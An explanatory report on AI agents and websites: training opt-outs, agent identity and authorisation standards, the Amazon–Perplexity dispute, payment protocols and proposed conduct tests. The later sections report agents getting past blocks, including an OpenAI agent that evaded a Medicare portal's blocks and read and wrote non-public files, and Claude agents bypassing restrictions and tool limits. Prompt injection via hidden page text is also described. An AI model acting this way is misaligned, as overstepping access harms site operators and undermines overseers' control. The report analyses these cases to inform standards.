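### One opt-out from AI training

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a shared way for websites to refuse AI training. Until then an owner had to name each company's crawler, and Liu and colleagues had counted 24 AI-related names by late 2024. The new proposal replaces them, for training, with one name that no crawler uses:

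```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

This example comes from the proposal, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, by Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic. A participating company reads the group as a preference against training on any page outside the press kit. A crawler may still load the other pages for search, because the group contains no rules about crawling.

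The design relies on existing software. Google's program for reading robots.txt ignores any line it doesn't recognise, so adding a new command such as "no AI training" has no effect. But any name can follow `User-Agent`, so crawlers can already read the new group of rules without a change in the format, as Sasson (2026) explains in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*.

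Sasson also warns that the star group never applies to the new name, so an owner who has refused every bot for years still states no shared preference about training until they add the new group. The companies' existing controls continue to work, and a site that refuses GPTBot by name keeps that protection.

None of the four companies had said by the end of October that it was already honouring the signal. Their plans differ in timing and in meaning:

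| Company | When it will start | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Owners can refuse grounding separately |
| Google | Early 2027 | Refusing training also refuses grounding in Gemini |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Its existing crawler controls stay in place |
| Anthropic | Work has begun, no date given | |

Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, lists the start dates for the shared signal. The most important difference between the companies is that Google plans to treat the signal as a refusal of Google-Extended unless a site has a separate rule for it, according to Google's statement in Schwartz (2026), *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*. Google-Extended covers both training and grounding in the Gemini app. Grounding means looking up web pages to support an answer while the AI is writing it. A museum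 that wants Gemini to cite its essays but doesn't want them in training data can't have both through these settings, because allowing Google-Extended would also allow training.

Microsoft lets site owners set separate preferences for AI training and grounding. Owners can also support Microsoft's own AI products without supporting the grounding services it provides to other companies. These controls replace an older opt-out based on two page tags, NoArchive and NoCache. Owners who rely on those tags must set the new preferences by 1 March 2027 or lose their restrictions, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*.

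The signal has no official standing at the IETF, although the IETF's AI Preferences (AIPREF) working group has spent nearly two years on the same problem. The group has adopted two drafts. *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, eds., 2026) defines the uses that an owner can refuse, and the other draft describes how to attach those preferences to a site. Kelley's document is an individual draft. Anyone can submit one, and the IETF receives over 1,000 a year. Kelley's draft borrows the group's definition of AI training, but the group has not yet decided whether to adopt the draft.

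Alissa Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, argues in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026) that support from the largest search and AI companies could make the signal a de facto standard whatever the IETF decides. Alex Springer, of the publishers' coalition SPUR, told Digiday that endorsing a draft before the IETF had reviewed it was "the antithesis" of the standards process.

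Springer is right that the four companies skipped the step at which publishers could have changed the text. But the IETF's preference for running code partly supports what they did, and site owners get a common signal sooner than they otherwise would. The companies' omissions are a more serious problem. Cooper notes that AIPREF has also mostly agreed on a definition of search. Google and Microsoft, which together run nearly the whole web search market, could have backed a matching signal that let an owner accept search and refuse training in two short groups, but they didn't. Their proposal also doesn't cover grounding or other uses of a page after training, though the industry's attention has moved to those uses. AIPREF is still arguing over how to define them.

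British regulation has gone further on search. Google-Extended doesn't cover the AI summaries in Google's search results, according to *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026). PPC Land reported that in June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority imposed a binding requirement on Google, and Google launched a separate opt-out for AI features in search, at first as a test. This control came with a regulator's order, whereas companies had voluntarily offered the control over training, where AIPREF had nearly agreed on a definition.

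Law probably helped with the training signal too. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, commit to respecting machine-readable preferences. Most of the largest American and European AI companies have signed, and Google cited the code when it announced its support for the signal. Meta hasn't committed to the shared signal, although a spokesperson wrote on X that the company supports publishers' ability to state preferences.

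This promise will be harder for outsiders to check than compliance with the original robots.txt. A site owner can see in the server logs that Bytespider loaded a forbidden page, which is how both compliance studies worked. But when Google's crawler loads a page for search, the logs look the same whether or not Google later trains a model on it. The new signal also puts a rule about use into robots.txt, although Google had published a video eight days before the announcement explaining that the file covers crawling and not how content is used, according to Southern (2026), *Google's Illyes*.

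A company can also get the page from someone else. Abu-Fadel reported that Paul Bannister of Raptive, which works with online publishers, called the signal "window dressing" because the four companies haven't promised to avoid material from third-party scrapers or from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. If Common Crawl copies an article, an AI company can train on it without sending its own crawler to the site. Bannister still thought the signal was worth adding as one control among many. An owner who wants to refuse training at four large companies will need to add only two lines. The benefits office could use the signal to keep its guides out of training data, but the office would still have no agreed way to tell an assistant whether it may fill in the claim form.

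## How agents prove who they are, and what happens when they do not

Amazon's Conditions of Use, the contract its customers accept, require AI agents to identify themselves in its shop, and Amazon decides whether to let them in. Amazon has tried to enforce this rule with technical blocks, a lawyer's letter and a lawsuit, and has found it much harder to enforce against an agent running on customers' own computers than against one running on its developer's computers.

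### Amazon against Perplexity

In November 2024, Perplexity, an AI search company, was buying things on Amazon for its users through a few Amazon accounts that it managed, which made returns awkward. Kaba (2025), in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, wrote on Amazon's behalf that Perplexity had agreed to stop until the two companies reached terms. In August 2025, Amazon found that the assistant in Comet, Perplexity's new web browser, was shopping inside customers' own accounts. The assistant looked like Google Chrome to Amazon's servers. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the assistant and blocked it when Perplexity refused. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version that got past the block.

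Amazon sued on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, and its Californian counterpart. Amazon's conditions of use were less useful because they most directly bind customers, and few shops want to sue customers over their choice of browser. Precedent seemed to favour Amazon. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had ruled for Facebook against Power Ventures. That ruling let a platform revoke a company's access even if users had willingly shared their passwords (Jones Day, 2026).

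On 9 March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit paused the order about a week later and cancelled it on 4 August. Its reasoning followed the path of a request, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini sets out:

1. A customer asks the assistant to find something on Amazon.
2. Her own browser loads the page from Amazon's servers.
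3. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction, such as which button to press.
5. Her browser carries it out and sends the next request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The CFAA punishes a person who accesses a computer, and the court held that the customer was the one accessing Amazon's computers, with the assistant as her tool. The CFAA is a criminal law, and courts resolve doubts about criminal laws in favour of the accused. On Amazon's reading, customers might have faced criminal liability for helping Perplexity get in.

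The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or product, but the court considered this concern abstract, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*.

The judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They ruled only on the temporary order and sent the case back to the lower court. A company that controls its agent more closely, or whose servers contact the shop directly, might still be liable under the CFAA. Contract and tort claims also remain open, and in a footnote the judges preserved Amazon's power to regulate its users through its terms of service.

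McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the decision as a better precedent than the one it replaced. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published the article, was less sure of the decision's consequences. In 2007 Ticketmaster won a case against a company whose software helped brokers buy up scarce tickets, and Goldman wondered whether the new reasoning would have left Ticketmaster to pursue only the brokers. A court can easily check which machine sent a request, but that doesn't settle who is in charge, since Perplexity's servers choose each click either way.

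### Amazon's block on Muse

In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, after asking Meta to remove Amazon from it entirely. Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). It relied on its Conditions of Use because, according to *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026), it had no name for Muse that it could refuse in robots.txt, and after the August ruling it could no longer rely on the CFAA.

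The second reason is probably too strong. Muse works through a computer or browser in the cloud, according to Cloudflare's description of personal agents in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026). If Meta's machines contact Amazon directly, the case looks much more like the ones the Ninth Circuit left open. Amazon may not need a court, though, because requests from a hosted agent usually come from its operator's network, and a shop can block those more easily than requests from millions of customers' homes.

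*Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI too. *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents* (Neely, The Verge, 2026) summarises reports that Charles Schwab, a broker, blocks agents from customer accounts, that Delta stops them booking flights, and that Yelp admits only those that pay for its data licence. Meta replied that a business that turns away a personal agent also turns away the customer using it.

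### The shop's right to refuse and the customer's right to choose

Amazon argues that apps that buy things for customers should operate openly and respect a seller's decision not to take part. It compares them to food delivery apps, which work with restaurants, and online travel agencies, which work with airlines. The comparison doesn't fit Comet very well, because a delivery app runs its own marketplace, while Comet's assistant works inside the customer's existing Amazon account. Using the assistant is closer to handing a friend your laptop and asking him to place an order.

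Perplexity replied that Amazon is "more interested in serving you ads, sponsored results" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). An agent can ignore sponsored products and rank the rest by what the customer wants. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, by a former Mozilla engineer, takes the customer's side. It points out that browsers have long blocked adverts and translated pages whether or not the site approved, and that W3C's design principles put users' needs above everyone else's. Mozilla joined the EFF, the digital rights group that resigned from W3C over copy protection, in a court brief supporting Perplexity.

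Amazon's security argument is stronger. An AI model reads the customer's instruction and the web page as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. A seller could hide a sentence in a product picture saying that the customer has changed her mind and wants the expensive version, and the model might act on it. This is called prompt injection, and nobody has a complete defence against it. Educated Guesswork acknowledges the risk but notes that ordinary browser flaws can do as much damage, and doubts that security alone explains the lawsuit.

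I think Amazon has a good case for requiring agents to identify themselves and a weaker one for blocking any agent it chooses. Knowing that software placed an order helps a shop investigate fraud, and disclosing this is little trouble for the customer. But a shop that can recognise an agent can also block it for skipping the adverts. According to Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to send a name that would have let Amazon identify and block its assistant.

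Suppose an AI assistant tries to make one purchase at each of 100 shops without identifying itself, and anti-bot checks block 20 of the purchases, leaving 80 completed. If it identifies itself, shops that accept agents let every purchase through and the others refuse. Identifying itself therefore lets it complete more purchases only if more than 80 shops accept agents. If better checks blocked 60 unidentified purchases, more than 40 shops would have to accept agents. The assistant's incentive to identify itself thus depends as much on how well shops detect unidentified agents as on how they treat identified ones.

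### Signing a request

A name alone is easy to fake, as the impostors calling themselves Googlebot showed. Web Bot Auth, a method that an IETF working group has been developing since 2025, lets a site check the name. It builds on an existing IETF standard for signing web requests and uses the same kind of key pair as a web certificate:

1. The agent's operator creates the key pair and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website.
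2. For each request, the agent lists what the signature covers and when it expires, and signs that list with the private key.
3. The site, or a proxy such as Cloudflare working for it, fetches the public key and keeps a copy for later requests.
4. The site checks the signature against the key and the expiry time against its clock. If anyone has changed a signed part, the check fails.

A signed request to the benefits office carries three extra lines, shown here with a shortened key name and signature:

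```
Signature-Agent: "https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");created=1796428800;expires=1796428860;keyid="k7Qx";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:dGhpcyBpcyBh:
```

The office uses the first line to find the key. In the second, `@authority` means the name of the site, and the two long numbers are times in seconds that limit the signature to one minute. A thief who copied the signature couldn't use it at a bank, because the bank's site name would not match.

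The signature proves that whoever holds the private key for `agent.example` signed a request to this office during the last minute. It doesn't cover the page address or what the agent typed into the form, unless the operator adds them to the list of signed items. It also doesn't show who the user is, whether she asked for the visit, or whether the agent is any good. A scammer can register a web address, publish a key and sign every request correctly.

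Someone therefore has to decide which signers to trust. Cloudflare runs the best-known list. Agent Community acknowledges that the list works for Cloudflare's customers but criticises it as "centralized and curated". To be listed, an operator has to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic, and it drops off if its traffic goes quiet.

Agents that run on the user's own machine are harder to cover. If Perplexity put its private key inside its Comet browser, anyone could download Comet and extract the key. Perplexity could keep the key on its servers and sign each request there, but then it would need a reliable way to know that the request came from Comet.

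### Permission from the person

The office also needs evidence that the woman agreed. OAuth, an IETF standard that many websites already use for "log in with" buttons, is the usual way to issue the sort of token that a budgeting app holds for a bank account. With a benefits claim it could work like this:

1. The assistant asks for permission to read her claim and save a draft, and sends her to the office's own login page.
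2. She logs in there. The page names the assistant and lists both permissions, and she approves them.
3. The office issues an access token that lasts ten minutes, and a second token that lets the assistant fetch new ones for 30 days.
4. The assistant attaches the access token to each request, and the office checks it before doing anything.
5. The assistant tries to submit the claim. The token doesn't include that permission, so the office refuses and asks the woman to submit the form herself.

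The assistant can only ask. The office decides which permissions exist, and the woman chooses among them. The token might contain:

```
{
  "sub": "claimant-4821",
  "act": { "sub": "https://agent.example" },
  "scope": "claim:read claim:draft",
  "exp": 1796429400
}
```

Here `sub` is the person, `act` is the party acting for her, `scope` lists the permissions and `exp` is the expiry time. Because the token names both the person and the agent, the office can tell from its records what she did and what the assistant did. If she cancels, the office stops renewing the token, and the assistant loses access within ten minutes.

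An ordinary access token works for anyone who holds it, like a cinema ticket. OAuth has extensions that tie a token to a key, so a thief would also need the private key to use it. A signature and a token do different jobs, and an office that handles money would want both. Neither shows whether the draft is accurate, because an assistant with permission to save a draft can save one with the wrong income figure.

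The bigger obstacle is that the office has to build all this. Where a website offers no such permission, an agent uses the customer's password or her open session, as screen scrapers did with banks. The standards for agents handing work to other agents are also unfinished. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that three separate groups discussed parts of agent identity at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco in November. One, on tracing delegation between agents, met in a "Birds of a Feather" session, which the IETF typically uses to decide whether a subject deserves a working group.

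### One purchase, from instruction to payment

Card payments are further along, because the networks already have contracts with nearly everyone involved. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both use Web Bot Auth to identify agents that have registered with the network, according to Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*. Suppose a man asks his assistant to buy running shoes for up to $120. In Visa's system the purchase goes roughly as follows:

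1. He adds his card to the assistant and confirms with his bank that the card is his. Visa replaces the card number with a payment token for this assistant, and records his limit.
2. The assistant visits a shoe shop and signs its request, marking it as browsing.
3. The shop, or Cloudflare on its behalf, looks up the assistant's public key in Visa's directory and checks the signature. The assistant gets in, where an unknown bot might have met a puzzle.
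4. It finds a pair for $104 and signs again at the checkout, this time marking the request as a payment. The signature includes a one-time code, so nobody can copy the request and send it twice.
5. The shop passes the payment token to its bank, which sends it to Visa. Visa checks that it belongs to this assistant and that $104 is within the limit.
6. The man's own bank approves the payment, and the shop ships the shoes.

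Step 5 would stop the assistant from spending $300, but if a hidden instruction on the page led it to buy a worse pair for $119, the order would pass every check. The man could complain to his bank, and the shop could show that a registered assistant had signed the order, but the protocol can't determine whether he got what he asked for.

The card networks' advantage is that they can exclude assistants. One that breaks Visa's rules can lose its registration, and with it the payment tokens that make it useful to shoppers. Visa has the same leverage over shops through PCI DSS, and it exercises that leverage through the same contracts.

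### Rival protocols

Several groups of companies have published ways for agents to shop, and they cover different parts of the purchase:

| Protocol | Launched by | Launch | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Pay | Mastercard | April 2025 | Registered agents and card tokens |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe | September 2025 | Checkout inside an assistant such as ChatGPT |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | October 2025 | Proving to a shop that an agent is registered |
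| Universal Commerce Protocol | Google, with Shopify and large retailers | January 2026 | Finding products, checkout and support after the sale |

Meta and Sierra, a company that sells customer service agents to businesses, back another, the Personal Agent Protocol. Together they have an interest in both the agents that people send and the agents that services run.

All of these started with companies, not a standards body. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released their protocol under an open licence, so anyone may use it, but at launch the two companies decided its contents. Google had more partners from the start, including Walmart and Target. That group was wider than the one it had for its transit format in 2005, but shoppers were not represented.

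Adoption depends heavily on business deals. OpenAI's protocol began with sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy and was to spread through shops on Shopify, which supplies software for many online stores. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* said in early 2026 that the Shopify partnership appeared to be over. Forrester expected OpenAI to gain from a new alliance with Amazon, which had announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI in February. TechSpot reports that Amazon now blocks OpenAI's shopping agent. If so, the alliance did not secure access to Amazon's shop. According to Neely, Google automatically enrolled Shopify merchants in its agent checkout. This could spread the Universal Commerce Protocol quickly, though merchants enrolled by default have not necessarily chosen to use it.

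The protocols are converging on a common way to verify an agent's identity. Rivals Visa and Mastercard both chose Web Bot Auth, because a shop gains nothing from checking two kinds of signature. OpenAI also signs its ChatGPT agent's requests with the IETF standard that Web Bot Auth is built on. This is a coordination problem for which a common solution is available, and none of these companies makes money from the signature itself.

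Checkout formats are converging much less. Whoever supplies the checkout is well placed to influence which products customers see first and to learn what they buy, so each company has a reason to prefer its own format. The split may not cost shops much. Visa, Mastercard and Stripe all endorsed Google's protocol when it launched, although Stripe had co-written OpenAI's. A shop that connects once to a payment company can let that company translate between formats, as scheduling vendors did when they added a GTFS export. Small shops could then use several protocols through one connection, but they would depend on the payment company.

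Delegation has no common solution yet. In November 2026 Cloudflare announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to take the problem to standards bodies. Its paper *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) lists 14 problems that agents cause for websites and argues that sites should be able to recognise, serve and hold accountable a user who comes through an agent as if she had come herself. Cloudflare hasn't named the coalition's members, so outsiders can't tell whether agent developers or consumer groups belong to it.

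### How many agents identify themselves

At the end of 2025, 21 of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index had no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were AI. Only seven published a stable name and a list of network addresses that a site could check. At least six used names resembling Chrome's and network addresses that looked like an ordinary user's.

A Chrome-like name isn't proof of bad faith. Websites often switch off features for browsers whose names they don't recognize, so new browsers copy the leading browser's name. Educated Guesswork notes that Chrome's name contains "Mozilla" and "Safari" for the same reason. Copying is harder to excuse once a site has asked an agent to identify itself and tried to block it. The disclosure figures come from companies' documents, so an agent may identify itself even if its maker hasn't documented it.

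The survey predates Muse and the agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026, and the newer evidence measures traffic instead of disclosure. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that automated visits make up more than half the traffic reaching sites on its network, and that AI agents are the fastest-growing part. Most of this automated traffic doesn't come from agents, since the total includes every search crawler and scraper. Cloudflare's November paper predicted that agents might soon outnumber people on the web but, as Rijo points out, gave no figure for their current traffic. No published count shows what share of agents' visits carry a signature, and a site can't easily count the agents that pass for people.

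### What identification reveals

Flanagan asks why anyone wants to identify an agent and what identification means for the person behind it. A signature identifies the operator, and how much that reveals about a user depends on how many users there are. If 5 million people share an assistant, a newspaper learns very little about any of them from its signature. Someone who runs a personal agent on a home computer and signs with a private key may be that key's only user. The key is then the same on every site the agent visits, so it works like a third-party cookie that the owner can't clear without changing keys.

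Websites also want to tell users of the same assistant apart. If one user tests stolen passwords with it, a shop that sees only the assistant's name must either tolerate the abuse or block everyone who uses that assistant. Cloudflare's new Hashed User ID control lets a site act against that one account. Hashing turns an account number into a code that is hard to convert back.

How well the code protects the woman's privacy depends on what the operator hashes. If it hashes only the account number, she has the same code at the benefits office, a pharmacy and a clothes shop, and any two of them could match their records. If it hashes the account number together with a secret and the name of the site, she gets a different code at each. The office can still recognise and block a returning abuser, but sites can't use the codes to track her across the web. A standard could require the second method,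 and I can't see a good reason for a public service to accept the first.

An assistant's developer learns far more than any website does. Comet navigates a page by sending pictures of it to Perplexity's servers. An assistant that worked the same way on a benefits claim would send its developer the woman's income, address and reasons for leaving her job. Web Bot Auth and OAuth let an assistant prove its identity and permissions to the website, but neither limits what the developer does with the pictures.

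### Services that cannot turn people away

Someone who can't reach the benefits office has nowhere else to claim, whereas a shopper can usually go to another shop. People who are blind or can't follow the form may depend on an assistant to apply at all. Users of Amtrak, the American passenger railway, and other companies reported new blocks on agents in October. Neely notes that agents also trigger systems meant to stop scrapers and fraud, so some of those blocks may be accidental.

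Anti-bot checks also block people. Suppose a benefits office gets a million visits a month, 5% of them from agents, and its software stops 90% of the agents and wrongly stops 1% of the people. It blocks 45,000 visits by agents and 9,500 by people, so about one blocked visit in six is a person's. If agents make up only 1% of visits, it blocks 9,000 by agents and 9,900 by people, so more than half of the blocked visits are people's. A shop might accept that to stop fraud, but a benefits office would be refusing thousands of visits from people it has a duty to serve.

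Requiring a signature from an approved list could exclude small, legitimate operators. A charity whose assistant helps a few dozen people a week with their claims might sign every request correctly but send too little traffic to get on a commercial list like Cloudflare's. To avoid this, a public office would have to keep its own list with no minimum volume, or accept any valid signature and judge operators by their record.

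The office can ask for different proof for different actions. Any software could read the public guides without a signature. Reading a claim or saving a draft would need the token, and the woman would submit the claim herself, by phone or at a counter if she can't use the page. An agent impersonating her could still read her claim and save a draft, but requiring her to submit it limits the damage even if the office doesn't detect the agent.

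## Can a standard say how an agent should behave?

A benefits office can learn from a signature which company sent an agent, but not whether the agent will stop when a page blocks it. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents kept going after it was blocked on a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the Australian benefits agency.

### What agents did on government sites

OpenAI's researchers had asked an internal model to look into public spending on medicine, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). The portal publishes figures on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It blocked the agent repeatedly, and the agent found a way around the blocks, read files that weren't public and wrote files to the server. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the government had no evidence of harm to any individual. Information Age (2026), in *Inside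 OpenAI's Medicare breach*, used emails tabled in parliament to reconstruct the dates:

| Date in 2026 | Days since the breach | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after reviewing billions of past agent runs |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
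| 11 September | 84 | Agency staff see the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | 88 | The agency confirms the flaw |
| 24 September | 97 | Albanese announces the breach |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done and at least 29 more to tell the agency. It later apologised and set up an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The prime minister's department (PM&C) called the timing and method of the disclosure "inadequate" in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. The government accepted all 18 recommendations in November, but this created no new duty to report, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out.

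A signature on the agent's requests might have let the agency trace the visit in June if anybody had looked, but it wouldn't have kept the agent out.

Anthropic found milder cases among its own agents, which *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups into four kinds. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own page-loading tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and notified each agency.

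These cases probably overstate how often a shopping assistant misbehaves, because they come from research and testing, and OpenAI's agent lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. But they also come only from companies that reviewed their logs and published what they found. A developer that never checks its logs has no incidents to report, so a short list of incidents isn't good evidence that an agent behaves well.

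### Duties to the user and duties to the website

The most direct attempt to describe good conduct comes from W3C's Technical Architecture Group, a small committee that advises on the design of the web. Yasskin and Capadisli (2026), in *User Agents*, define a user agent as software that interacts with websites on behalf of its user. Browsers are the familiar example, but the definition also covers AI systems that act for people. W3C's *TAG Note explained* (2026) summarises the three duties that such software owes its user:

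- **Protection:** it keeps the user safe, and reveals her data to sites only as she prefers.
- **Honesty:** it explains what is happening in terms she can understand, including what it does automatically.
- **Loyalty:** it puts her interests above those of everyone else, including the company that made it, and doesn't obstruct her if she wants to switch.

For the woman claiming unemployment benefit, honesty would mean telling her that the draft is saved but not yet submitted. Loyalty would rule out steering her to a paid claims service in return for payments to the assistant's developer.

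Nobody can be found in breach of these duties as written. Yasskin and Capadisli intend the standards that user agents implement to make them specific, rather than for them to serve as requirements on their own. W3C and its members haven't endorsed the document, though W3C has separately taken the position that an agent acting for a person owes that person loyalty, transparency and safety.

A larger gap is that the agent's duties are owed only to the user. At the Medicare portal, the users were researchers who wanted spending data, and the agent was, if anything, too loyal to them. A conduct standard for public services also needs a duty to the service, which is hard to write because websites restrict access in two different ways. The Medicare files were closed to everyone, while Amazon's shop is open to customers but closed to their AI assistants. Agent developers, websites and users could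 probably all accept a rule that an agent may not go where its user couldn't. But Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over whether an agent may go wherever its user could, and a committee is unlikely to settle that with better wording.

### Letting each website write its own rules

A permission file avoids the need for one answer, because each site gives its own. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose a file called agent-permissions.json, which sits at a fixed address like robots.txt but covers what an agent does on a page rather than which pages it loads. The benefits office might publish this one (leaving out some required details about the file itself):

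```
{
  "resource_rules": [
    { "verb": "click_element",
      "selector": "#submit-claim",
      "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true } },
    { "verb": "click_element",
      "selector": "#book-appointment",
      "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": { "rate_limit":
        { "max_requests": 2, "window_seconds": 3600 } } }
  ],
  "action_guidelines": [
    { "directive": "MUST NOT",
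      "description": "Tick a declaration for the claimant." }
  ]
}
```

An agent may press the submit button only after a person confirms. It may press the booking button at most twice an hour, the kind of limit that would stop agents from taking every appointment. The guideline at the end is in ordinary English because no button or link corresponds to it. A site can also use the file to point agents to an interface built for software, so they don't need to press buttons.

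Marro and colleagues suspect that many agents would follow such rules if sites gave them the chance, as the big search crawlers mostly follow robots.txt. Sites could then block only the agents that don't. The researchers concede that a file can't align anyone's incentives, and that scrapers often ignore robots.txt because they want as much data as possible.

It isn't clear which group assistants will resemble. A search engine loses little by skipping a closed page, but an assistant that gives up on a booking because of a limit looks worse to its user than a rival that ignores the limit. The office would also struggle to catch the rival. It can count bookings only if it can tell that they came from the same agent, and it can't see whether a person confirmed the claim, because that happens on that person's screen.

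Agents that obey the plain-English guidelines they find on websites are also open to prompt injection. A dishonest shop could publish a guideline that agents MUST enter the customer's date of birth. The format would be much safer if agents followed only the guidelines that forbid actions and ignored any that require them.

### Certificates for companies and certificates for products

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the best-known AI standard that a company can be certified against. It covers how a company manages AI. The company must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibility to named people, assess risks and effects on people, keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An outside auditor checks that this system exists and operates.

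The standard sets no limit on what a product may do. A company can identify the risk that its agent will ignore a refusal, record it, decide that it is acceptable, and still pass. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, and Claude took the actions described above in 2026. The certificate still has some value, because looking through old runs and notifying the affected agencies is the kind of procedure the standard asks for. But a benefits office can learn from the certificate how the company is organised, and very little about what the agent will do with a claim form.

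Private schemes go further by testing the agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched in 2025, certifies agents against its own standard, AIUC-1, and sells insurance for the losses they cause. This gives it a reason to certify carefully, because it pays the claims if it certifies a bad agent. An acquiring bank, by contrast, loses little when a shop it has passed as secure gets hacked. But the insurer also wants customers, which gives it some reason to be lenient, and it writes the standard as well as selling the certificate. The scheme best suits firms that sell agents to other businesses, because those buyers ask for proof. It is less likely to reach free phone assistants, since people rarely ask for proof before installing one.

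NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative has so far focused more on security and identity than on conduct. It began by asking for comments on agent security and on a paper about how agents should identify themselves and obtain authorisation, and by inviting companies to industry-specific listening sessions. It also plans security evaluations that would help consumers compare agents, which could become the closest thing to an official test. But a security evaluation measures whether an outsider can hijack an agent, and no attacker was involved in what the Medicare agent did.

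### Turning one rule into a test

Nearly everyone would agree that an agent should stay within the permission it was given. To turn that into a conformance test, someone has to decide what evidence counts. Suppose the woman has let her assistant read her claim and save a draft, but not submit it:

| Clause | What the log records | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|
| After a refusal, the agent stops and tells the user | Every request, and the office's answer to it | Trying to reach the same result by another route |
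| The agent enters only facts the claimant gave it or approved | Each entry on the form and where it came from | An entry with no source, or one from a file she didn't offer |
| The agent stops when she cancels | The time she cancels and the time of each request | Any request after the access token runs out, for instance with her saved password |
| The agent reports truthfully what it did | Its final message to her | Leaving out or misstating any action in the log |

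Under the refusal clause, an assistant that presses "submit" once and gets an error may only have been finding out what it is allowed to do. If it then opens her email, finds her password and logs in as her, it has broken the rule. By this definition, the Medicare agent broke the rule as soon as it looked for a way around the first block, well before it touched a file.

The office can check the refusal and cancellation clauses from its own logs if it can recognise the agent, but it can't check where an income figure came from or what the assistant told the woman afterwards. To check those clauses, a tester needs either invented claimants whose correct answers are known in advance or the developer's own logs, which the developer controls.

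None of the clauses covers whether the assistant reads a payslip correctly, so accuracy needs a test of its own.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the tester runs the assistant through n trials and sees no breach. The true breach rate could still be above zero, because the assistant may have been lucky. If it breaks a rule with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is:

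`(1 − p)^n`

The largest breach rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result is the p that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

`p ≈ 3 / n`

This is the 95% upper bound on the breach rate. To see what it means for a benefits office, suppose the assistant handles 50,000 claims a month:

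| Clean trials | Upper bound on the breach rate | Breaches a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 150,000 | 0.002% | 1 |

At 50 cents of computing per trial, 3,000 trials cost $1,500 and 150,000 cost $75,000. A large developer could afford either. A charity that helps a few dozen people a week couldn't afford the larger test, and it handles so few claims that it hardly needs that much certainty. A sensible standard would therefore tie the number of trials to the number of people an agent serves.

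The standard must also specify in advance what happens after a breach. With one breach in n trials, the upper bound on the breach rate rises to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 4,700 trials rather than 3,000 to support the same claim of 0.1%. If the standard lets a developer discard a bad result and retest, the test loses most of its value. An agent with a true breach rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a breach, but with 12 attempts its chance of passing at least once is 46%.

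### Why a clean result can still mislead

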